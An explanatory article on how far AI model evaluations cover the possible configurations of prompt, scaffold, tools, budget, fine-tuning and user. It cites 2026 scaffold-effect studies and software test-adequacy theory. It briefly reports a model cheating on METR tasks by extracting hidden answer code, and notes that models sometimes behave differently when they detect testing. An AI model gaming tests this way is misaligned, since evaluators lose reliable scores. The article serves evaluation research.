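# Test coverage of AI models across prompts, scaffolds, tools and users

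## Configurations of a model and how many there are

An AI model's test coverage is the share of the possible ways of using it that testers have tried. People put the same model, usually a large language model, to very different uses. A student types questions into a chat window, a company connects it to its source code and email, and a well-funded group trains it further on its own documents. Developers and government institutes test such models, partly to learn whether they could help somebody do serious harm, but testers only try a small part of what users will go on to do. Test results from before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system turns out to be, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, calls the "evaluation gap".

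Such tests measure either capability or propensity. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, or help someone do it. A propensity evaluation measures how often a model behaves in a given way when it could do otherwise. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, discusses both and calls propensity tests "alignment evaluations". The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's safety report on a coding model, includes both kinds. One of its capability tests consists of virology questions, on which human experts score 22.0% and the open model gpt-oss-120b scores 40.7%. Its only propensity test measures honesty as how often a model gives answers that contradict what it has learned.

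In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR's usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a human expert's work) at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR regards neither figure as a robust measurement.

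### What a score belongs to

A model, in the narrow sense, is one set of trained weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Given a stretch of text, the weights yield a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software does most of the rest, including picking tokens from those probabilities. The scaffold, which many sources call the "harness", is the software around a model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls (requests in the output to run a program) and decides when to stop. *When Agents Fail* (2026) writes the agent that model *m* forms with harness *h* as *H<sub>h</sub>*[*M<sub>m</sub>*], the harness applied to the model. This notation leaves out the task's environment and its rule for success.

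A configuration is a specific combination of prompt, scaffold, tools, compute budget, fine-tuning state and user with which a model is used. Every test score comes from a particular configuration, because running a model fixes all of these, if only by default.

Published benchmark scores tend to omit the configuration choices behind them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists what the software does to produce an ordinary score. It builds the context, calls tools, parses the model's output, retries after errors, summarises a history that has grown too long, and stops. Each step involves a scaffold decision, but the score carries only the model's name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe the frustration when two papers report different scores for the same benchmark and model name, and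 a reader cannot tell whether the scaffold, sampling settings, subset of questions or grader version explains the difference.

Propensity scores also depend on a model's configuration, perhaps even more than capability scores do. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), the procedure for locating a model on a behavioural scale includes pushing it from −3 to +3 with different system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's request). If system prompts can do that, how cautious a model is depends on which prompt it is given. METR likewise thinks that a scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can change how often a model cheats. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capabilities perform differently, in predictable ways, when their propensities differ, so anything that shifts a propensity can also shift a capability score.

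### The factors, one by one

A factor is one thing that varies between configurations, and its levels are the values it can take. Where one factor ends and another begins is partly a matter of convention, but seven factors cover most of what a tester has to plan for.

The prompt is all the text that a model receives before it answers. Someone whose laboratory procedure has failed can type one line asking why, or paste in the whole protocol and results and ask for a step-by-step diagnosis, and these are two levels of the prompt.

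METR described several scaffolds in a comparison it ran in February 2026. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result, and repeats. In Triframe, an advisor copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several copies propose actions in parallel, other copies rate the proposals, and only the top-rated one runs. OpenAI's Codex is also a simple loop, with a better tool for editing files, while Anthropic's Claude Code can start helper agents to search code or plan. Codex and Claude Code also have much more elaborate built-in prompts, which for instance tell the model to keep a to-do list. So a tester who changes the scaffold has usually changed part of the prompt as well.

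Tools are outside functions that a model can call, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or a web browser. A model may get a long multiplication wrong without tools and right with Python. Because a user can combine tools freely, each set of tools is a separate level of this factor.

The budget is the number of tokens and amount of time a model may use on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, raised the limit on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million, and scores rose by about 12 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a far larger budget added about 0.3 points. The same number of tokens can also go into one long attempt or several short ones, and which worked better varied by benchmark, so a single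 figure does not fully describe a budget.

Fine-tuning is further training on additional examples, which changes the model's weights. A user might train a released model on ten years of a company's support tickets. Developers also make fine-tuned versions of their own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's safety framework as calling for capability tests on a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may require a separate variant of the model. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the framework also calls for fine-tuning during the tests.

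The actor is the person or organisation using the model, with its skill, money, time and materials. Developers worry about novices in particular. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. An automated test has no human in it, so the evaluator imitates the actor through the wording of prompts, the budget and the number of tries. McFadyen and colleagues treat the high-budget end of their curves as evidence about well-resourced actors and the low-budget end as evidence about poorer ones. Measuring uplift, which is how much better an actor does with the model than without it, requires human participants and a comparison group.

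Context of use is everything about the setting that the other factors leave out. For example, a mistake or a malicious instruction can do more damage when a coding agent runs inside a firm's network with working passwords than when it runs in a sealed container. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists permissions and incentives among the things that benchmarks may omit, and concludes that an assessment has to cover the configured system together with its operating conditions. A test is also a context, and models sometimes behave differently when the input contains signs that they are being tested.

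A configuration also includes smaller settings that few people would think of as choices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, lists several in *Best Practice* (July 2026), written for outside testers: how randomly the software samples tokens, how much reasoning effort the model may use, whether safeguards are on, and which provider serves the model. The same underlying model may have materially different capabilities when served by different providers.

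Elicitation means searching for the factor levels that get a model to show the most it can do. (The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the word more loosely, for bringing out ability to whatever degree the evaluation needs.) METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical routine. METR staff pick a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set of tasks, then run the resulting configuration on a separate, larger set. The published figure therefore describes one configuration found by a short search. If a longer search would have found a better one, the difference in score is the elicitation gap.

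### An invented campaign

Suppose a team wants to test one model for one dangerous capability and draws up what looks like a modest list of levels.

| Factor | Levels | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt style | 10 | 10 |
| Scaffold | 5 | 50 |
| Tools | 12, each present or absent: 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 sets | 204,800 |
| Budget | 4 | 819,200 |
| Fine-tuning state | 4 | 3,276,800 |
| Actor type | 5 | 16,384,000 |

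The team attempts each of its 100 tasks 3 times, so each configuration takes 300 runs. At an assumed 10 dollars a run, testing one configuration costs 3,000 dollars and testing the whole list costs about 49 billion. A budget of one million dollars would cover 333 configurations, or 0.002% of the list. Even at ten cents a run, the whole list would cost around 490 million dollars.

An evaluation by METR takes about 1,000 runs and typically one to two weeks, while the hypothetical campaign would need 4.9 billion runs. The number is so large mainly because of the tools. The other five factors make only 4,000 configurations between them, which would cost 12 million dollars to test. The count also assumes a single context of use and leaves out sampling, reasoning effort and provider.

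*PLE* (2026), short for Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, includes an unusually clear table of settings. It lists 14 models and 8 scaffolds by version number (Claude Code 2.1.296, Codex 0.162.1 and so on), each model's highest reasoning setting, no internet access, a 6-hour limit and 3 runs per task for each pairing of model and scaffold. The 112 pairings are a lot by current standards, but each model appears in just 8 configurations, which differ only in scaffold. The table has no rows for fine-tuning or type of user. PLE doesn't particularly need them, because its purpose is to compare agents on engineering work.

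Evaluations of dangerous capabilities do not cover many more configurations. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it ran 170 tasks with its main scaffold and a budget of 32 million tokens per attempt. It also tried two other scaffolds on a slightly different set of tasks, and stated that it had not assessed misuse, persuasion or chemical and biological risks. McFadyen and colleagues used a single scaffold and varied whether the model was told if its answers were right. Even so, with six models, two feedback conditions, 398 tasks and five attempts at each, they had nearly 24,000 runs. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested five models with two scaffolds each, for ten configurations in all. The researchers kept each model's other settings the same across its two scaffolds so that any difference would come from the scaffold. This is good experimental practice, but it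 means the study did not measure how those other settings affect results.

### Where the growth comes from

The campaign's count covers which tools are available but not what happens once a run begins. With all 12 tools present, the model, not the tester, chooses one at each step, so 20 successive calls can follow 12<sup>20</sup> different sequences, about 3.8 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Including what the model types into each tool would multiply the figure again. If every one of the campaign's 4.9 billion runs followed a different sequence, they would cover about one sequence in 780 billion. Most of these sequences are surely pointless, but three attempts at a task can cover at most three of them, so even a single configuration is never tested completely.

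Some of the growth comes from multiplying many factors. A thirteenth tool would double the campaign to 32,768,000 configurations. That is too many to test in full, but they can all be listed, so a tester can draw a sample from them by a stated rule.

There is no finite list of possible prompts or fine-tuning datasets. A team that tests "ten prompt styles" has defined those groups itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 production systems, and no one supposes that the entrants found them all. A team can report that it tried 500 prompts and how it chose them, but a claim to have covered 5% of prompts would be meaningless because there is no total to divide by.

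Some scaffolds and tools do not exist yet on the day of the test, so a larger testing budget cannot cover them. The next release of Claude Code or Codex will be a new scaffold, and people will write tools that nobody had thought of. These additions could have a large effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent capability gains have come increasingly from training techniques applied after the main training run and from extra computing power at the time of use. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge later.

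### What a tester does with the list

The safest way to reduce the number of configurations is to drop combinations that cannot occur. In *PLE*, for example, two of the 14 models have no reasoning setting, so they cannot be tested at "highest reasoning effort". In the invented campaign, suppose that one of the five scaffolds is a plain chat loop that cannot call tools, and that two of the five actor types can reach the model only through a service without fine-tuning. The chat loop then has one tool set instead of 4,096, and those two actor types have one fine-tuning state instead of four. This leaves 9,175,600 configurations, which reduces the total by a little under half.

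Merging levels shortens the list far more. Testers group levels that they believe would give the same result, which software testers call an equivalence class, and test one member of each group. Say the team sorts its ten prompt styles into four classes and its twelve tools into five groups, each switched on or off as a whole. The five groups make 32 tool sets, and the campaign shrinks by a factor of more than 300, to 28,896 configurations at about 87 million dollars. That is still too many, so testers then sample from what remains. The reduction from merging depends entirely on the belief that the configurations nobody ran would give the same results as the ones tested.

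Token budgets can be merged without running each one separately. McFadyen and colleagues logged how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its final score, so one run with a large limit also gave the result for every smaller limit. Doing the same would reduce the campaign's four budgets to one. The results would not be quite exact, because an agent that is told how many tokens it has left, as in METR's scaffold comparison, may work differently with 8 million than with 32 million.

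Whether two configurations can be merged can depend on the model. METR found no significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which would support merging those two scaffolds for that model. But Codex seemed to do markedly worse than METR's own scaffold when METR tried it with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It can also depend on what is being measured. Two system prompts that make no difference to a model's chemistry score may make a large difference to how often it deceives its user, so a team that measures both capability and propensity may need a separate set of classes for each.

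Different versions of a model sometimes end up under one name without anyone deciding to merge them, as happened in the same November 2025 evaluation. METR received one checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) on the 4th and another on the 7th. On the 12th it learned that a bug might have affected the later one and that it should ideally rerun its tests.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final configuration. The logs will contain most of this, but not the levels that a tester merged or ruled out in advance, because those never ran. The tester has to record those assumptions separately. The invented campaign needs at least four entries: ten prompt styles treated as four, twelve tools treated as five, no tools in the chat loop, and no fine-tuning for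 two of the actors. Each entry should include the reason for the assumption and what would invalidate it. For example, the fine-tuning assumption no longer holds once the developer publishes the weights.

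## How much scaffold, tools and question format change the result

Before merging two configurations, a tester needs some idea of how much their results differ. In 2026, several researchers measured this by changing the software around the model while keeping the model and tasks fixed. The differences ranged from undetectable to 28 percentage points, and much of that variation comes from which models and tasks they tested.

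### Three scaffolds on one benchmark

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. ReAct is a simple loop. In planner-actor-rater, one copy of the model plans, another acts, and a third checks the answer and can send it back. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without any tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Five models attempted 139 questions three times under each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs completed.

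The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 86 harder questions. A run that ended in an error counts as a wrong answer. The figures in parentheses exclude runs that hit one specific error on the provider's side.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 (50.7) | 22.5 (24.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 (74.4) | 59.7 (71.0) |
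| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 (83.7) | 65.5 (82.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The headline gap of 28 points, between Opus's scores of 55.8% and 83.7%, is probably too large because it leaves out runs that hit the provider error. There were 314 of these, all with Claude models in the two planning scaffolds, because the error came from a web-fetching tool that ReAct did not have. It occurred after the software had trimmed earlier steps from the context, which happens in long runs, and long runs are probably the ones on harder questions. Leaving them out therefore favors the planning scaffolds. Counting them as failures is too harsh and shrinks the gap to 14 points, so the true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

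The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools and acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct measures the combined effect of the loop and the tools.

Only the two planning scaffolds had identical tools, which makes their comparison the most informative part of the study. Moving from planner-actor-rater to planner-then-executor lowered Haiku's score by 20 points and raised Gemini's by 11, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. For Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. A tester who had tried these two scaffolds only on Opus would have treated them as equivalent and missed Haiku's 20-point drop.

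Starace predicted before collecting any data that the three flagship models would be less sensitive to the scaffold than Sonnet and Haiku. The prediction failed, though how clearly depends on how the errors are handled. Excluding the runs with errors, Opus has the largest gap between best and worst scaffold on the harder questions (28 points, against 26 for Haiku and 22 for Sonnet). On the 53 easier questions, the gaps shrink with capability as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. If those runs count as failures, Haiku has the largest gap at both levels. GPT-5.5, a flagship model, has gaps of only 4 and 6 points. So it isn't safe to assume that a stronger model will be less sensitive, but the study doesn't establish that stronger models are more sensitive either.

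The gap statistic is the best of three scores minus the worst, so it can never be negative, and chance alone produces a gap. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap on the harder questions has a confidence interval of 2 to 13 points, which excludes zero, but the interval for the direct comparison between its best and worst scaffolds includes zero. Starace also ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, although the registered plan had it on. A separate planning step may help a model more when it cannot plan in its own reasoning, so the gaps might be different in ordinary use.

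### Main effects and interactions

A main effect is how much the result changes when one factor changes level, averaged over all levels of the other factors. An interaction is how much that change depends on the level of another factor. Model and scaffold interact for Haiku and Gemini, since changing the scaffold changes their results by different amounts.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports an even more extreme case. Gringras gave the same questions to six models in four ways: directly, through ReAct, through a scaffold in which a critic reviews the first answer, and through map-reduce. In map-reduce, one call splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls ("workers") answer them, and a last call combines the answers. The questions came from four benchmarks measuring social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion) and whether a model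 refuses the right requests. After exclusions, the analysis covers 60,112 scored answers.

Here are the results for two of the models on sycophancy, as the percentage of answers that did not go along with the user:

| | Asked directly | Map-reduce | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | 40.6 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | 20.4 |
| Average | 30.0 | 31.0 | 30.5 |

The main effect of map-reduce is the change in the bottom row, a gain of 1 point. Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8, so the scaffold's effect on the two models differs by 35.6 points. Across all five models with usable sycophancy data, the average change was 0.4 points. (Gemini 3 Pro dropped out of this benchmark because the provider had served a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

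Variance decomposition divides the total variation in a set of results among the factors and their interactions. In this table, every cell is the overall average of 30.5, plus or minus 10.1 for the model, 0.5 for the scaffold and 8.9 for the interaction. Opus under map-reduce, for instance, is 30.5 + 10.1 + 0.5 − 8.9 = 32.2. The squares of the three terms are about 102, 0.25 and 79, so the model accounts for 56% of the variance, the scaffold for 0.1% and the interaction for 44%. The scaffold's own share is misleading by itself, because the choice of scaffold moved both models by more than 15 points.

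Across the full data, Gringras attributes 15.1% of the variance to the benchmark, 0.5% to the scaffold and 1.5% to the interaction between scaffold and benchmark. These percentages look small partly because they are shares of the variance in single answers, each either safe or unsafe, and single answers vary a lot whatever the tester does. A factor that lowers a pass rate from 50% to 40%, which most people would call a serious drop, explains only 1% of that variance.

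The same arithmetic gives a scaffold figure close to the published 0.5%. The average safety rates were 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. The variance among those four averages is a little over 0.4% of the variance among single answers, even though map-reduce scored 7.3 points lower than direct questions. The benchmark's share is large because the benchmarks ask for different things and some are much stricter. Asked directly, models gave the desired answer on 90.8% of the bias questions and 33.8% of the sycophancy questions, the stricter of the two sets. Scaffold explains 33 times less variance than benchmark, but that ratio is of little use in deciding whether a tester can skip scaffolds.

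The 7.3-point average loss also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered the truthfulness score by 19.3 points and raised the refusal score by 8.4. With more refusal questions and fewer truthfulness questions, the average loss could have been zero.

### Question format

Map-reduce did much of its damage by changing the question. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the call that splits up the question tends to drop the answer options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found the options in half of the inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the workers. The workers were answering an open question, and the last call had to match their answers to a letter.

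When he gave the options back to the workers on 200 questions, Opus recovered 91% of what it had lost, GPT-5.2 recovered 40%, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The new prompt also told workers to consider the options, so the missing options may not fully explain the loss, even for Opus. Still, at least part of the scaffold's apparent harm to safety came from the change in question format.

In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 matched questions in both formats. These are the average scores.

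| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Models looked safer but less knowledgeable with open questions than with multiple choice. The format also changed which model resisted sycophancy best. GPT-5.2 led in multiple choice, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus, and Opus led with open questions, with 75.0% against 60.0%.

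The scoring differed as well as the format. A program read the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open ones, so Gringras treats the differences as differences between whole measurement procedures. Evaluators who change the format usually have to change the scorer too, so they will see the combined effect in practice. But the 19.6 points can't be read as a change in the models' behaviour. Some of the samples are also small, with 30 questions in the truthfulness comparison.

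Changing only the scoring method can reverse a finding. An earlier version of the study used keyword rules to detect refusals, while the current version uses a model as the judge. Four of five exploratory findings changed. One measure of DeepSeek's behaviour fell by 14.2 points under the keyword rules but rose by 3.6 points under the judge.

The wording inside a scaffold also affects results. Gringras built three versions of a scaffold that made the same four calls and differed only in how forcefully they told the model to look for bias. The mildest moved accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points for every model. The most forceful lowered it for all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Models began answering that a question could not be settled even when the passage contained the answer. But strong warnings about common misconceptions raised truthfulness scores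 for all six models, by up to 18.7 points. Each level of the scaffold factor therefore needs to specify the reviewer's instructions, not only that there is a reviewer.

The study's version of ReAct had a calculator, a scratchpad and a search function that covered only the prompt, and models used a tool in about a quarter of the runs with logged steps. ReAct lowered scores by less than a point on average, but this is weak evidence about the effect of a scaffold with a web browser and a command line. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models. Without Opus, the average loss under map-reduce falls from 7.3 points to 5.6. None of the benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, and he leaves open whether scores on weapons knowledge, for example, would shift with format in the same direction.

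### Coding agents

In coding, the evidence for large scaffold effects is weaker. METR found no significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct with Opus 4.5, or between Codex and METR's own Triframe scaffold with GPT-5. It measured uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recomputes the result many times on random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

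METR checked whether its test had been unfair to the commercial products. Its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so staff rescored those runs. They also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, but its time horizon barely changed. Some of the remaining disadvantage probably arises because developers built the products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply.

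The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that scaffolds don't matter for coding, and the 14.5% result leans towards Codex being worse. Codex might also do better with GPT-5-Codex, the version of the model made for it. METR doubts that this would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling would be a large change for anyone comparing a model with a danger threshold. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 does better with Triframe, so which of its two default scaffolds works better may depend on the model.

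Opus 4.5 showed no difference in METR's comparison, but on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, it scored 45.9% with one scaffold and 55.4% with another. The two pairs of scaffolds may differ in quality, or the scaffold may matter more for some kinds of coding task than for others.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, through three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, but token use differed far more. Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and about 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many, and the ratio for MiniMax was similar. If this is right, an actor with a fixed budget could make about 40 attempts with one scaffold for every attempt with the other, a difference that a table of pass rates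 would not show.

The figure of 40 is doubtful, however. Goose reports a single total, while the totals for the other two scaffolds include cached tokens (text that the provider has already processed and charges less for). Goose's total is about 750 tokens per turn, against about 26,000 for OpenCode. That is very little for an agent that must resend its instructions and history at each turn, so Goose's total may leave out some tokens. Vats and Golev list differences in accounting as a likely part of the gap. A large difference in cost probably remains, but the exact ratio is too uncertain to use for budgeting.

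With 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points of the pass rate, and the 8-point difference has a confidence interval of 0 to 18 points. The paper's pass rates also disagree with its breakdown of failures by one or two solved tasks for several pairings. Even so, the effect of the scaffold may depend on the type of task. On tasks that involved writing a new program, the OpenHands scaffold solved 69% and the other two solved 38% each. This comes from eight tasks and two models, so it could be luck, but an overall score would hide such a difference.

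### How many scaffolds a ranking needs

Most of these studies compare only a few scaffolds, and their conclusions might change with different ones. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) study how large this effect could be in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applying generalizability theory to about 31,000 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. Psychologists developed this branch of statistics to judge how well a test score would hold up under other questions or examiners.

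They define the reliability of a ranking of models as

*V*<sub>M</sub> / (*V*<sub>M</sub> + *V*<sub>MT</sub>/*t* + *V*<sub>MS</sub>/*s* + *V*<sub>R</sub>/(*t* × *s*))

where *t* is the number of tasks and *s* the number of scaffolds. *V*<sub>M</sub> is the variance from lasting differences between models. *V*<sub>MT</sub> and *V*<sub>MS</sub> are the variances of the interactions of model with task and model with scaffold, and *V*<sub>R</sub> is everything left over. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking would come out the same on new tasks and new scaffolds of the same kind. The scaffold's main effect doesn't appear, because a scaffold that helps every model equally leaves the ranking alone.

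Adding tasks shrinks two of the unwanted terms but does not change *V*<sub>MS</sub>/*s*. If *V*<sub>M</sub> and *V*<sub>MS</sub> are equal, then even with unlimited tasks, reliability cannot rise above 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.8 with four. From real data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would improve the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097.

Their other estimates depend heavily on whether the ranking is of complete systems or of models alone. Across benchmarks, reliability runs from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems (a model together with its scaffold) and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. They also estimate how closely two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the order of the models, and this agreement ranges from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another. On some benchmarks, then, a different scaffold would give a rather different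 ranking of the models.

These estimates rest on only two or three scaffolds for each of the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which supplied most of the data. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, 13 models appear in 14 pairings of model and scaffold, so at most one model ran under both scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues use a Bayesian method that fills such gaps with prior assumptions and information from other benchmarks. The resulting estimates are usable, and their error bars reflect the uncertainty, but for a benchmark like USACO hardly any direct evidence supports them.

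By contrast, a 2026 study by Franck Ndzomga, cited by Starace, covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations across eight benchmarks, and found that scores shifted with the scaffold but the order of the models stayed stable. A stable order offers little reassurance in tests for dangerous capabilities, which usually depend on whether one model's absolute score crosses a threshold. A scaffold that raises every model by 10 points changes that score without changing the ranking.

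### Tools on their own

Tools made up most of the count in the invented campaign, but these studies provide the least evidence about them. None of them changed the set of tools while keeping the scaffold the same. Starace changed both at once by accident, Gringras used tools that hardly mattered, and each scaffold that Vats and Golev tested came with its own tools.

A team could fill part of this gap with a small pilot that runs two scaffolds, ReAct and planner-then-executor, each with a web browser and with a search tool. Attempting the campaign's 100 tasks three times in each of the four configurations would take 1,200 runs and cost $12,000 at $10 a run. If the runs were independent and about half succeeded, the team could estimate the average difference in success rate between the two tools to within about 6 percentage points either way.

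The interaction between scaffold and tools is harder to measure, because it is a difference between two differences and each of the four cells holds only a quarter of the runs. Its margin of error would be about 11 points. Cutting that to 6 would take four times as many runs, 4,800 in all, and cost $48,000. Testing two scaffolds and two sets of tools on a single model would then use about 5% of a million-dollar budget.

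## Deciding when a test suite is thorough enough

A pilot helps a team decide which factors to vary. The team also needs a rule for when to stop testing, because its budget covers only a tiny fraction of the possible configurations. Software engineers have the same problem with ordinary programs and call such a rule a test adequacy criterion. Pezzè and Young (2007) define it as a predicate, a statement that is true or false of a program and a test suite taken together. One example is "The tests run every line of the program."

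Passing every test in a suite means little without a criterion for whether the suite is thorough enough, because even a faulty program can pass a suite with one easy test. Under an ideal criterion, any program that passed an adequate suite would be correct. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) recounts how researchers looked for a criterion that was both reliable (all suites that meet it give the same verdict) and valid (if the program has a fault, some suite that meets it finds the fault). No computable criterion is both, and the field moved on to practical approximations. So even for an ordinary program, passing a suite that meets such a criterion doesn't prove that the program is correct.

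### Covering a program

Most of these approximations are structural, meaning they count the parts of the code that the tests have run. The function below decides whether a person may delete a file. Its specification requires the person to be an administrator and to have confirmed the deletion, so the `or` in line 3 is a fault and should be `and`.

```
1  def may_delete(admin, confirmed):
2      allowed = False
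3      if admin or confirmed:
4          allowed = True
5      record(allowed)
6      return allowed
```

Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. A single test, with an administrator who has confirmed the deletion, runs all six lines. The function correctly allows the deletion, and the test passes.

Branch coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false, so the team adds a test with somebody who is not an administrator and has not confirmed. The function correctly refuses. This test would catch a missing line 2, because `allowed` would have no value and the function would crash at line 5. The original test would still run every remaining line and pass. Neither test finds the wrong `or`, though, because `or` and `and` give the same result when both conditions are true or both are false.

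Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision while the others stay fixed. Line 3 needs three tests for this: neither condition true, only `admin` true, and only `confirmed` true. The second test fails because the function lets an administrator delete the file without confirming. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests to satisfy MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 1,024. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a poster by Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Virginia Tech, notes that life-critical aviation software has to meet this standard, but that it "doesn't fit neural nets".

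A test suite with full MC/DC can still miss a fault. Suppose the specification also forbids deleting system files, but the programmer forgot to write that check. No code corresponds to the missing rule, so measuring which lines and conditions the tests cover can't reveal the omission, and only someone who reads the specification would think to test for it.

### Weyuker's axioms

To judge the criteria themselves, *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) proposed axioms that a good criterion should satisfy. Only two of the five criteria it examined satisfied them all. A 1988 follow-up, *The Evaluation of Program-Based Software Test Data Adequacy Criteria*, added axioms to exclude more unsuitable ideas of adequacy.

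One axiom, applicability, holds that every program should have some test set that meets the criterion. Many criteria require tests to follow particular paths through the code, but some programs contain paths that no input can reach, so no test set for those programs is adequate. Frankl and Weyuker (1988), in *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria*, point out that most path-based criteria violate the axiom for this reason.

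Under Weyuker's monotonicity axiom, an adequate test suite stays adequate when somebody adds tests to it. Monotonicity of performance in AI models is a separate assumption that adding tools, compute or skill never lowers performance. People can write an adequacy rule to satisfy the axiom, whereas monotonicity of performance is an empirical claim that may be false. If an agent does worse after gaining a web browser, its performance isn't monotonic, but this doesn't affect whether an adequate suite stays adequate when tests are added.

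A criterion can satisfy a few axioms without being sensible. Memon's lecture slides on software testing describe "Gödel adequacy", in which every program has a unique number and a suite is adequate if it contains that number. This criterion satisfies the axioms that every program has an adequate suite and that adding tests never makes an adequate suite inadequate, but it has nothing to do with what the program does.

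Antidecomposition, one of two further axioms about programs made of parts, requires that there be cases where a suite is adequate for a whole program but not for one of its components. Course slides from the University of Maryland give the example of a program that reads two numbers and passes them to a general sorting routine. The routine never receives more than two items, however thoroughly the tests cover the program, so the tests are not adequate for the routine.

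Anticomposition, the converse, requires that there be cases where a suite is adequate for one program, and the outputs that program produces from it are adequate tests for the next, but the suite is not adequate for the two programs joined together. This excludes criteria that don't cover how the programs interact.

Statement coverage fails both axioms because a set of tests runs every line of a program if and only if it runs every line of each component.

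An AI agent's parts are its model and its scaffold. Anticomposition implies that testing the model thoroughly with direct questions and testing the scaffold's own code thoroughly may still not test the agent thoroughly. For example, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold usually lost the answer options before the model got to answer. Testing the model with direct questions and the scaffold with a dummy model might not have revealed this.

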